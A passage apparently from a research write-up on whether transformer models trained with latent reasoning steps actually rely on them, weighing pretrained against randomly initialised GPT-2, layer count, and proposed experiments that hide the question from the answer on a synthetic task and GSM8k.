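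These figures probably exaggerate the effect of pretraining. The models with random weights had a simplified version of the task and a different form of step supervision. Their accuracies also fell far below 50%, so removing the thoughts probably disrupted their output as well. Layer count may matter too. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues held parameter count fixed, a wide two-layer model lost 65 points of accuracy without its thoughts, while a narrow 12-layer model lost about two. But the narrow model was much less accurate to begin with, so it may have failed to learn a useful computation.

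A direct test would be to train GPT-2 on Cheng and Zhang's task from both pretrained and random weights, with and without the bottleneck. If only the pretrained model without the bottleneck did not use its thoughts, the shortcut from question to answer would be the main obstacle. If the pretrained model failed both with and without the bottleneck, something about its weights would make the computation itself harder to learn.

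Hiding the question from the answer in the same way on maths problems would show whether the explanation extends to the failures on GSM8k. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the model could still attend to the question while answering. If hiding the question raised accuracy well above that of direct answering, the thoughts could have been useful all along, and training had found an easier route. If accuracy stayed the same or fell, forcing the model to use its thoughts would not be enough to teach it what to compute in them.
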